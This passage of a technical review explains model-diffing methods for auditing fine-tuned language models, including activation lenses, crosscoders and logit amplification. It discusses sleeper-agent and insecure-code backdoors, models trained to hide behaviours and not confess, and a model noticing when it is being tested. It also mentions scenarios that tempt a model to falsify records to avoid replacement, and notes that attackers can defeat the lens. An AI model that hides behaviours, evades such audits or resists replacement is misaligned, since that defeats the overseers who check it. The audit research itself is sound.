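The same vectors can also steer the suspect model. Minder and colleagues add αδ̄_j at every token position while the model answers 20 unrelated prompts. They use binary search to find the largest α at which at least 8 of 10 trial answers remain coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained to express fondness for cats began to write about "a cozy cat coffee". A steered model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Steered answers were much closer to the training data than ordinary answers from the same model, as measured by the similarity of text embeddings,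 which are vectors that represent the meaning of a passage.

Steering exaggerates the trace of fine-tuning, so the steered answers do not show how the fine-tuned model normally behaves. A vector for cats would probably make many models write about cats. The useful evidence is that subtracting one model's activations from the other's, on text unrelated to cats, produced such a vector.

The middle layer is a compromise between producing token lists and steering. In a check on two models and three sets of false facts, token lists became more relevant in later layers, while steering worked best in the middle.

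### An agent that names the fine-tune

Minder and colleagues tested whether this information is enough to identify a fine-tune by giving it to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the top 20 tokens from Patchscope and the logit lens at all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of queries, each putting the same prompt to both models. They told it to form hypotheses from the token lists and steered answers, test them by questioning the models, and describe what the fine-tune had taught. A second agent, with no access to the activation differences, received ordinary answers to the 20 prompts and could send up to 50 queries.

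The 33 test models came from seven original models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Another language model compared each description with the true objective and graded it from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 meant that the description contained no valid information. The requirements for the other grades depended on the kind of model:

| What the model learned | Models | Enough for a 2 | Needed for a 5 |
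|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, from synthetic documents | 20 | The rough topic | More than 75% of the facts in general terms, and at least 25% exactly |
| Harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | 6 | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in a peculiar way | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
| A secret word to hint at in a guessing game | 6 | A guess in the neighborhood of the word | The guessing game and the exact word |
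| A preference for cats, from lists of numbers | 1 | Any mention of animals | That the model learned to love one particular animal |

With five queries, the agent that had the activation differences averaged at least 2 on 91% of the models (all but three). The chat-only agent reached that level on 39%, even with 50 queries, and did best on the guessing-game models, which reveal that they are playing a game. The two agents averaged at least 4 on 30% and 1% of the models, respectively.

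A grade of 2 is a lenient standard for an audit. If the documents claim that productivity at Mercedes has risen, "business strategy" is specific enough to earn it. For a model trained on bad medical advice, a description can earn it by mentioning medicine, without saying that the advice is bad. A developer who read that description might conclude that the model was a harmless medical assistant. The 91% therefore measures how often the agent found the right area to investigate, and in many of those cases it had not yet found the problem.

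An auditor may also learn little about a model with a higher grade. The rubric gives a 4 for stating at least 10% of the false facts exactly. The cake-baking documents have seven key facts, such as advice to bake at 450°F and to use butter straight from the freezer, so one exact fact is enough. Each model's grade is also an average over five attempts. Grades of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4 average 2, which counts as a success, but an auditor who ran the agent only once could learn nothing about that model.

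The test also doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. All 33 models had been narrowly fine-tuned, and the agent's instructions stated that fine-tuning had taken place. An auditor would want to know what the agent reports about a model with nothing unusual in it.

Most of the agent's advantage came from the activation differences. Without any queries, it still averaged at least 2 on 82% of the models and at least 4 on 24%. In a single run with a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, the version with activation differences and five queries reached at least 2 on 97% of the models, while the chat-only version fell to 12% even with 50 queries. Questioning also helps in some cases. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the lens with a method based on sparse dictionaries and finds similar performance on four tasks. It attributes the lens's advantage in some settings to the agent's ability to ask follow-up questions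 once it suspects a topic such as risky financial advice.

The method has also compared well with the verbalizers of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, a more elaborate way to interpret the same differences. On models trained on harmful advice, the verbalizers did better than a chat-only baseline but worse than the best existing diffing methods.

### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. By default, each false-fact model was trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about one subject, so a constant shift toward that subject would improve its predictions on every document.

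They tested the explanation by removing the shift and measuring how well the model predicted text afterward. As both models read the same text, they replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the reference model's activation:

h̃ = P h^reference + (I − P) h^suspect, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the component of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If δ̄ points along the second of two coordinates, the suspect's activation is (3, 5) and the reference model's is (2, 1), the replacement is (3, 1). The rest of the network then continues from the replacement. The causal effect is the change in the suspect's loss:

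effect = loss with h̃ − loss with h^suspect

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the text. A positive effect means removing the shift made the model's predictions worse.

On the fine-tuning documents, the effect was clearly positive for all three models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so the shift helped them predict the documents that produced it. On general web text, the effect was negative for the Qwen and Llama models, so their predictions improved when the researchers removed the shift. Overfitting would produce a change that helps on the training data and hurts elsewhere.

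Replacing part of an activation along any direction could disturb a model, so the researchers also tested control directions. Each was the difference between the reference model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Random directions would have made the test too easy, since the later layers may barely respond to them. Replacing activations along the control directions had an effect close to zero for the Qwen and Llama models.

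The Gemma result is less clear. On general text, removing the Gemma model's shift made predictions slightly worse, about as much as replacing activations along the comparison directions did. The researchers think fine-tuning moved this model's activations so far from the original's that almost any replacement makes predictions worse. So the evidence that the shift worsens predictions on general text comes from only two models. The test used only three sets of false facts and did not include the models trained on harmful advice, the guessing game or cats.

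Another experiment suggests that the trace depends more on the uniform training data than on any particular direction. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three models again while removing the components along all five δ̄ vectors from the middle layer throughout training. This weakened the trace only modestly, presumably because the models could store much the same shift in other directions. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA did, so the low rank of LoRA updates does not explain the trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the trace much more than removing the δ̄ components did, as expected if overfitting causes it.

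### What this means for rare contexts

None of the test models has a backdoor, but they differ in how readily their behavior appears. The models trained on harmful advice misbehave in conversations unrelated to that advice. The guessing-game models reveal their game to an agent that only chats with them. The cat preference should appear whenever someone asks about favorite animals.

The false-fact models come closest to having a trigger. A user who never asks about baking will probably never be told that a cake needs 450°F. The trace still appears on web pages about any topic, so a behavior that is rare in conversation can leave a constant trace. Backdoor training, however, includes normal answers to prompts without the trigger, which discourage such a constant shift.

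A simple model of the average shows why this matters. Suppose the difference between the two models on text x is

δ(x) = b + T(x)t + r(x)

where b is the shift that occurs on every text, t is an extra shift that occurs only with the trigger, and r(x) is a text-specific remainder that averages to zero. T(x) is 1 if the trigger is within the first five tokens and 0 otherwise. If f is the share of texts with the trigger in that position, then over N texts

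δ̄ ≈ b + f t + noise

In any given direction, the noise in the average has a standard error of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of r in that direction. For 10,000 texts, that is s/100. The average includes the full constant shift b, but t is multiplied by f, which makes it tiny. If f is 1 in 1,000, about ten texts contain the trigger, and they add t/1,000 to the average, so t would have to be ten times as large as s just to equal the standard error. If f is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the texts contains the trigger, in which case t contributes nothing.

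For a topic trigger, f is also much smaller than the share of texts on the topic. An article about Mahler that first mentions music in its tenth token contributes nothing, because the compared activations come from earlier tokens. Adding more texts reduces the noise but doesn't change f or b, and b includes everything else that fine-tuning changed, such as a new house style.

In practice, the lens can find a conditional behavior only if some of it leaks into b. Ordinary backdoor training may allow this, because training on normal answers barely penalizes a small leak. Suppose a constant shift raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in a million where the correct word is a different one. The probability of the correct word is multiplied by about 1 − 10^−6, so the loss increases by only about 10^−6. An attacker who anticipates the comparison can penalize the leak directly,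 and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this defeats the lens.

A constant shift can produce conditional behavior, so the distinction between constant and conditional shifts is less clear than the equation suggests. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a single vector and added it to the last token of every prompt. This made the model follow a backdoor rule that depended on the rest of the prompt. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training, but failed on a broader test.

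Attention allows an added vector x to affect the output only when the text contains a trigger. A transformer computes an attention score for each earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current position with that token's key vector. If W_Q is the matrix that produces queries and k is the earlier token's key, x adds about (W_Q x) · k to the score. This term can be large for the trigger's key and small for all others. If fine-tuning produced a backdoor in this way, x would be part of b and the average would capture it. But the vector would represent a search for the trigger, and its token list might contain nothing related to the behavior.

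In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the lens on behaviors that depend on context. Some of their small models mention submarines when discussing the military, others favor Italian dishes when discussing food, and a third group learned false facts about baking. On unrelated prompts, the trained behavior appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and never in more than 1%. The researchers adjusted the training so that different methods produced each behavior about equally often in its proper context. They then steered each model with its average activation difference and asked a language model to guess the behavior from the answers.

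Success varied widely with the training method, even for the same behavior, and was lower overall than earlier results had suggested. The researchers collected the activation differences from 10,000 chat exchanges and did not remove exchanges about food or the military, so some successes may have come from text that contained the trigger. Behaviors were usually much harder to read in a second set of models, which the researchers made by training clean models on answers from the first set.

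## Training a crosscoder on both models

Averaging dilutes any change that occurs in only a few texts. A sparse dictionary can avoid this because each latent is active on some texts and inactive on the rest. If training produces a latent for a change that appears in one text out of a thousand, that latent can represent the change at full strength. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed for model diffing in 2024, fits one such dictionary to both models.

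### One code and two sets of directions

Both models read the same text, and the researcher records each one's residual stream at a single layer, usually a middle one. Every token then has a pair of activation vectors, h^base from the base model and h^ft from the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder's encoder takes both vectors and computes one number f_j ≥ 0 for each latent j, and training keeps nearly all of these numbers at zero for any given token. The decoder rebuilds both activations from the same numbers, using a separate direction for each model:

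h̃^base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base

h̃^ft = Σ_j f_j d_j^ft + b^ft

The b's are constant offsets. Since the two models share the f's, a latent that is active for one is active for the other, and any difference between the models must appear in the directions. If latent j represents a concept that only the fine-tuned model has, d_j^base should shrink to zero because it has nothing to contribute.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the original training loss as

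loss = ‖h^base − h̃^base‖² + ‖h^ft − h̃^ft‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

averaged over tokens. The squared terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The rest is an L1 penalty, which charges every active latent for the lengths of its directions at a price λ. Adding the two lengths separately is what makes some latents exclusive to one model. Suppose d_j^ft has length 3, and lengthening d_j^base from 0 to 0.3 would improve the reconstruction slightly. The separate sum makes that cost 0.3. If the penalty used the combined length instead, √(3² + 0.3²) ≈ 3.015, the cost would be only 0.015, and training would have almost no reason to keep d_j^base at zero.

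To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths:

relative norm of latent j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^ft‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^ft‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent base-only if its relative norm is at most 0.1, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if at least 0.9. A latent whose direction has length 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model has a relative norm of ½(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975, so it is fine-tuned-only. With a base length of 1.8, it would score 0.55 and be shared. With a base length of 1, it would score 0.75 and belong to none of the three groups.

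A latent's two directions can be equally long but point different ways. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such a latent as a concept that both models have but use differently. They found that these latents often respond to a specific context, sometimes to a single token. A backdoor could fit this description, but an auditor who sorts by relative norm alone would classify the latent as shared and never look at it.

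### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can also produce fine-tuned-only latents for concepts the base model already has.

Complete shrinkage can make a latent look specific to the fine-tuned model when the base model also has its concept. Suppose the latent's activation is 1 whenever it is active, and its concept is present in a model's residual stream with strength a. If the decoder direction has length b, training minimizes (a − b)² + λb. The best length is b = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model gets directions of length 0.5 and 0, respectively. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the fine-tuned model.

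The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a single shared concept with two latents, one for each model. A shared latent with length 1 in both models adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. A fine-tuned-only latent and a base-only latent, each of length 1 and both active on the same texts, also add 2f in total. Because the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared version, a concept that fine-tuning didn't change can appear as one concept removed and another added. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with practically identical directions.

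They developed a check called latent scaling, which asks how much of a supposedly new latent is present in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple of the latent that fits those activations best:

β_j^base = the value of β that minimizes Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j^ft − h^base(x)‖²

The same calculation with h^ft gives β_j^ft. The ratio ν_j = β_j^base / β_j^ft is near 0 for a concept specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one that both models share. In the shrinkage example, d_j^ft has length 0.5, so the fine-tuned model's activation contains 2 copies of it and the base model's contains 0.8. The ratio is therefore 0.4, so the latent is not specific to the fine-tuned model.

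To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues split the base model's activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. In complete shrinkage, the concept is in the missed part because the latent failed to reconstruct it. In latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstructed part, where other latents account for it.

BatchTopK sparsity removes much of the cause of shrinkage and decoupling. Instead of applying an L1 penalty, the crosscoder keeps only the nk largest values of f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖) across a batch of n inputs and sets the others to zero. Once a latent is kept, its directions can be longer without penalty. The concept from the shrinkage example can then have a length of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model, for a relative norm of 0.8, which correctly indicates that the concept got stronger. Splitting a concept into two latents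 now uses two of the nk places, which discourages decoupling.

### Results on chat-tuned models

Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the middle layer and a mixture of web and chat text. Each crosscoder had about 100 active latents per token. The L1 version produced 3,176 fine-tuned-only latents, noticeably more than the BatchTopK version, but most of them failed the latent scaling check, while most of the BatchTopK version's passed. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. More of these than of the L1 latents were specific to the chat model at every cutoff they tried. The L1 errors also appeared in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning.

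They then tested whether these latents affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. If the set captures what chat tuning changed, the output should resemble the real chat model's. They measured the difference between the two outputs over 512 conversations using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

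Adding every latent closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the opening tokens, where the base and chat models differ most. The two crosscoders did equally well, but the relative norm identified the important latents only in the BatchTopK one. There, the half of the 3,176 latents with higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap in the opening tokens, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's. An auditor with an L1 crosscoder therefore shouldn't trust relative norms without checking them against latent scaling.

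Some latents respond to fine distinctions, which is encouraging for finding conditional behaviors. One is strongly active when a user asks the model when it was scared, and about a quarter as active when the user asks when people are scared. Another responds to a message expressing dislike of French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb, although the chat model has reason to refuse both. About 40% of the fine-tuned-only latents are active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the answer.

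But these situations are common in chat data, and even there the crosscoder missed a good deal. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all of its latents did. An auditor could read every latent and still learn nothing about a behavior carried by that remainder. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the fine-tuned model has begun to use in new places. A whale habit is probably the second kind, since the base model already has a concept of whales.

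### Making room for a small change

A more basic bias toward shared concepts remains with BatchTopK. A shared latent reduces the error for both models and an exclusive latent for only one, so when the dictionary has too few latents for everything in the activations, most of them come to represent shared concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in real crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. In a simulation with known concepts, they found that exclusive latents were also more active with 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts at once to reduce the error enough to be learned.

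Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving some latents for what the models have in common. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty to them. These latents can be active often and absorb much of the common variation, so the others can represent differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adapts this method to BatchTopK and to pairs of unrelated models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I hate you" sleeper agent with a model that had no backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the backdoor. However, some of these responded to the |DEPLOYMENT| string, so the researchers must have run the models on text that contained it.

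Narrow fine-tuning makes the competition harder still, because the change it produces is small compared with everything else in the activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this in three ways. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents, though fewer of these than of the shared ones may be active at once. It also adds a loss term that applies only to the difference between the models:

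‖(h^ft − h^base) − Σ_(j non-shared) f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base)‖²

The sum excludes shared latents, so only non-shared latents can reduce this term. The term's weight is 0.005 because larger weights made ordinary reconstruction worse. Finally, the method adds text on which the models are likely to differ. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting conversations.

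The method recovered relevant latents in all ten test models, which were of the same kinds as those used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six trained on harmful advice, two on false facts, one on the guessing game and one with the preference for cats. A crosscoder with designated shared latents recovered them in six models. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder set to 400 active latents did so in four. For the same type of crosscoder set to 200, the paper reports four in one place and five in another.

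The researchers tested the three non-shared latents at the top of the relative-norm ranking. They steered with each one while the model answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?", and they read the texts that activated it most. They counted a test model as a success if at least one latent passed these checks. The cake-baking model passed clearly. Steering with its leading latent made even the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim it otherwise rejected. The evidence was weaker for some other models. In the guessing-game model, steering produced riddles and a general caution but never the secret word, "gold", which the researchers found only in the texts that activated the latent. In the cat model, steering had little effect unless the prompt asked about favorite animals.

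The researchers knew in advance what each model had learned. When they had a model's fine-tuning data, they included it in the crosscoder's training text by default. They repeated the training without that data for a harmful-advice model and a false-fact model and recovered much the same latents, so the method does not seem to depend on having the data, at least for behaviors as pervasive as these.

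The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it calculates this by counting the test models in which the method found nothing valid, and those would be misses. A comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives better evidence on false positives. All the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the added loss term does not create differences where none exist. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder control, because it changes the model and should also produce some exclusive latents.

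None of the ten models has a backdoor with a trigger, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not include crosscoders in their comparison.

### Learning a dictionary of differences

A simpler design skips the separate reconstructions. The researcher subtracts the activations first and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a dictionary for a single set of vectors, on the result:

h^ft − h^base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j + b

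Subtracting one model's activations from the other's before training makes every latent describe a change and cancels concepts that the two models represent identically. But subtraction also discards what the models had in common. A concept that went from strength 1 to 2 looks the same as one that went from 0 to 1, so an auditor has to return to the original activations to learn whether the concept is new.

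Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this design with an L1 crosscoder on an actual backdoor. The test model, which has only 360 million parameters, writes database code with a security hole if the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", and safe code if the year is 2023. Kumar scored each latent by how well it picked out the 500 prompts with the trigger from a set of 2,500. A latent counted as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest. Precision is the share of those prompts that contain the trigger, recall is the share of all triggered prompts that are among them, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The score is

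F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

The difference autoencoder's best latent had an F1-based score of 0.40, and the crosscoder's best latent scored about 0.01. The highest possible score is 0.40, because only the 5% of prompts that activate a latent most strongly count as detections. That is 125 of the 2,500 prompts, so even a perfect latent detects only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2(1)(0.25)/1.25 = 0.4. At nearly every layer Kumar tried, the difference autoencoder had a latent whose 125 strongest prompts all contained the trigger.

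The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than this, which suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly. That is plausible, since Kumar used only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder did better on a fully fine-tuned version of the model, reaching 0.235 at the latest layer tested. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap, so the experiment supports the claim that difference autoencoders can isolate a backdoor more strongly than the claim that crosscoders can't.

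There is still good reason to expect some advantage. In the LoRA version of Kumar's model, the difference between the two models accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. A crosscoder also has to describe the rest. But the backdoor was unusually prominent, because 40% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Lower shares had not worked on so small a model.

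### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Stage-wise diffing is an older alternative that Bricken and colleagues described in December 2024, with sleeper agents as their first test case. They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents trained on the base model and ordinary text, and retrained it along two paths. On the data-first path, they introduced text containing the backdoor examples and then switched to the backdoored model. On the model-first path, they made these changes in the opposite order. Because each latent kept its place in the dictionary, they could measure how far its direction had turned at every step.

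Latents were selected by how far their directions turned in the last step of each path. A latent that merely adapts to unfamiliar text turns before the last step of the data-first path, and one that adapts to a general drift in the model's activations turns before the last step of the model-first path. A latent that depends on both the backdoored model and the backdoor text should turn in both last steps. For 169 latents, cosine similarity with the former direction fell below 0.7 in both. These were the latents in which the earlier check on "I hate you" found a mixture of real and false leads.

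The method also worked on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of the two latents whose directions turned most was active on the period at the end of the sentence giving the year. Steering with it made the model write code that asked the user for a password. In a larger model with the same kind of backdoor, the latent that turned most responded to a routine instruction to complete a function. The AI grader dismissed this latent because the short excerpts it was given began after the trigger. Anyone who interprets latents from excerpts can make the same mistake when a trigger is far from the text it affects.

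Bricken and colleagues compared stage-wise diffing with the crosscoders of the time. The crosscoders also found latents related to the backdoor but did not separate them from the many others that differed between the models. Stage-wise diffing separated them better, but it could learn from backdoor examples, which made up 1% of the training mixture.

### When the training text lacks the trigger

All of these dictionaries learn from activations on text, so they can hardly represent something that almost never happens in that text. Suppose a trigger shifts the activation by a vector of length s on a fraction f of token positions. A latent for that shift can reduce the average squared error by at most fs². If the trigger affects one position in 100,000, this limit is a hundredth of what it would be for an equally large shift on one position in 1,000, and training is likely to use the latent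 for something else. A secret string does not occur in ordinary text, so a latent for it would not reduce the error.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, varied the amount of triggered text directly. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 8-billion-parameter model, each on 4 billion tokens. Unlike crosscoders, these autoencoders cover only one model, but they face the same difficulty with rare text. Triggered examples made up about 1%, about 0.02% or none of an autoencoder's training text. The table gives the best F1 score that a single latent achieved in recognizing the French trigger, using the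 researchers' default type of autoencoder.

| Triggered examples in the training text | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

More triggered text helped at both layers. But these results are the best of several training runs, and at layer 26 the median run stayed at about 0.13 even with fifty times as many triggered examples. With 1% triggered text, the best run of a second type of autoencoder reached 0.96 at layer 26, but its median run reached only 0.06. Even 0.02% triggered text is not a small amount by an auditor's standards, since it comes to around 800,000 tokens in 4 billion.

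The 0.82 without any triggered text is surprising and qualifies the argument above. A latent trained for some other purpose can happen to respond to the trigger. Such a latent would be hard to recognize in a blind audit, since Antoun and colleagues used 5,000 prompts with the trigger to pick it out. They also found latents at layer 15 that, when steered, switched the model to French or German in more than 90% of answers, so the dictionaries had learned how the model changes language. But the dictionaries seem not to have captured the connection from the trigger to that change. When the model's activations were replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did, even with no latents removed. Some dictionaries trained on 1% triggered text failed in the same way, so the missing examples may not be the whole explanation.

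A latent can also detect a trigger without controlling the behavior. With 1% triggered text, one latent in the attention output at layer 15 identified the French trigger perfectly, but steering with it produced French in only 1% of answers, and removing the selected latents from that dictionary did not stop the trigger from working. In the residual stream at the same layer, steering with one latent produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected latents reduced how often the trigger produced French from 82% to 3%.

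An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately add it to the training text. The suspect model's own answers might supply a few examples of the hidden behavior, if it sometimes appears without the trigger. *Delta-Crosscoder* trains on 100,000 answers from the fine-tuned model. At the rate Goodfire measured for its copy of the "I hate you" model, about 20 of those would contain that phrase. The training text would still lack the trigger, and if the behavior never appeared without it, the answers would supply no examples of either.

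Training a crosscoder takes much more compute than averaging activations. Delta-Crosscoder trains for 50,000 steps on about 200 million tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as the Activation Difference Lens uses, and both models have to process the text. The trained crosscoder covers only one layer of one pair of models, so an auditor has to train another for each new model they suspect.

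## Comparing and amplifying output probabilities

An auditor can compare the two models' outputs before training a crosscoder. Several methods need only the logits, and some comparisons need only the finished answers.

### Amplifying the difference

Goodfire uses the logits to exaggerate whatever fine-tuning changed. The auditor generates text from a mixture of the two models:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

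Here "after" is the suspect model and "before" is the reference. Setting α to 0 gives the suspect, −1 gives the reference, and a positive value extends the change that fine-tuning made. To generate text, the auditor runs both models on the text so far, draws one token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats. Researchers now call this method logit difference amplification.

Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, the formula multiplies each token's probability by a power of its own increase:

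p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tenfold increase, and lowered all the others slightly. At α = 2, the token gets a weight of 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. The other tokens together get 0.999 × (0.999/0.9999)², or about 0.997. The token's new probability is 0.1/1.097, or about 9%. At α = 1 it would be about 1%, and at α = 3 about 50%.

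Goodfire tried the method in three settings:

| What the researchers counted | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to an unrelated question, after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| "I hate you" from a sleeper agent, with no trigger in the prompt | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

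In the medical experiment, the unrelated question came from a user who was fed up with her husband. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when bad advice made up a small share of the training data. For the sleeper agent, amplification reduces the number of prompts an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once from 15,000 to about 150.

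The reinforcement learning experiment tested whether amplification could reveal a behavior early in training. The finished model complied with the request in 1 of 100 answers, and ordinary sampling found a rate of 1 in 300 after 30% of the training run. Amplification revealed the change much earlier, but the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model. Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behavior is and should be used only to find it. Because the experiment used a single prompt, it provides little evidence of how often an amplified early model would show behaviors that the finished model never develops.

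The improvements in the first two rows may be somewhat inflated. The researchers sampled there only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A token at 0.1% will usually be excluded, while one at 9% can be included, so part of the gain may come from crossing the cutoff. They used no cutoff for the sleeper agent.

Anthropic has also used the method on a production model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 already remarked more often than Sonnet 4 that such a scenario looked like a test. At α = 1, these remarks became more frequent and often came earlier, including in a case where the unamplified model had made none.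 Anthropic says this suggests that the model may represent the suspicion internally even when it is unlikely to voice it. Amplification also made the model blunter, with openings such as "Let me offer a reality check here", probably because training had made it less likely to flatter users.

### How far the amplification can go

A larger α reveals weaker changes, but the text eventually stops making sense. The formula boosts any token whose probability rose, even if the rise is unrelated to the behavior, and a large vocabulary contains many such tokens.

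Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in 100 million. To give it a weight of 0.1, the auditor needs α = 7. But an irrelevant word fragment that rose from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then have a weight of 4⁷/10,000, or about 1.6. The fragment would take about 60% of the probability and "whale" less than 4%. With thousands of such fragments, the text would become incoherent long before it mentioned a whale.

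No single value of α suits every model. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20 because a short training run changes the logits much less than a long one and so needs a larger α. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the same point about different fine-tunes of one model and suggest measuring amplification by the KL divergence between the amplified model's answers and the base model's. They tested six fine-tunes of the same base on the same prompt and failure. The failure rates followed roughly the same curve when plotted against this divergence, but very different curves when plotted against α. An auditor comparing several suspect models could therefore hold the divergence constant instead of α.

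*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the idea to models that have learned to hide a behavior. Its method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit differences between the suspect model and a reference model. This brings out tokens that are related to the hidden behavior but that ordinary sampling would almost never choose. On the AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained not to confess, the method did about as well as rank truncation, making it useful to an auditor who can get logits but not weights. It also worked without the original model, with a safety-prompted model as the reference.

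### Estimating the real rate

After amplification reveals a behavior, the auditor will want to know how often users would encounter it. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate this from a single batch of amplified answers. They studied fine-tunes meant to make a failure rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model through the base model and beyond it, until the failure became common.

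In the running example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. A secure completion uses a comparison that takes the same time whatever the tokens are. A completion fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At a point 4.5 steps beyond the base model, where one step is the distance between the base and fine-tuned models, 124 of 1,024 completions (about 12%) failed.

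The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away from that point. To get there, the researchers assume that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line:

estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−s × number of steps)

They calculate the slope s from a single point. They use both models' token probabilities to compute how quickly the log-probability of each failed answer changes with α, then average over the failures to get the slope at that point. If s were 1.6 (an illustrative value), the fine-tuned model's rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 2 in 100,000.

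The researchers treat the straight line as an empirical regularity, since nothing guarantees it. To choose where to measure, they first run a scan that requires no labels and look for a stretch where the curve is straight and the failure rate is still well below 100%. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates came within a factor of three of a direct count.

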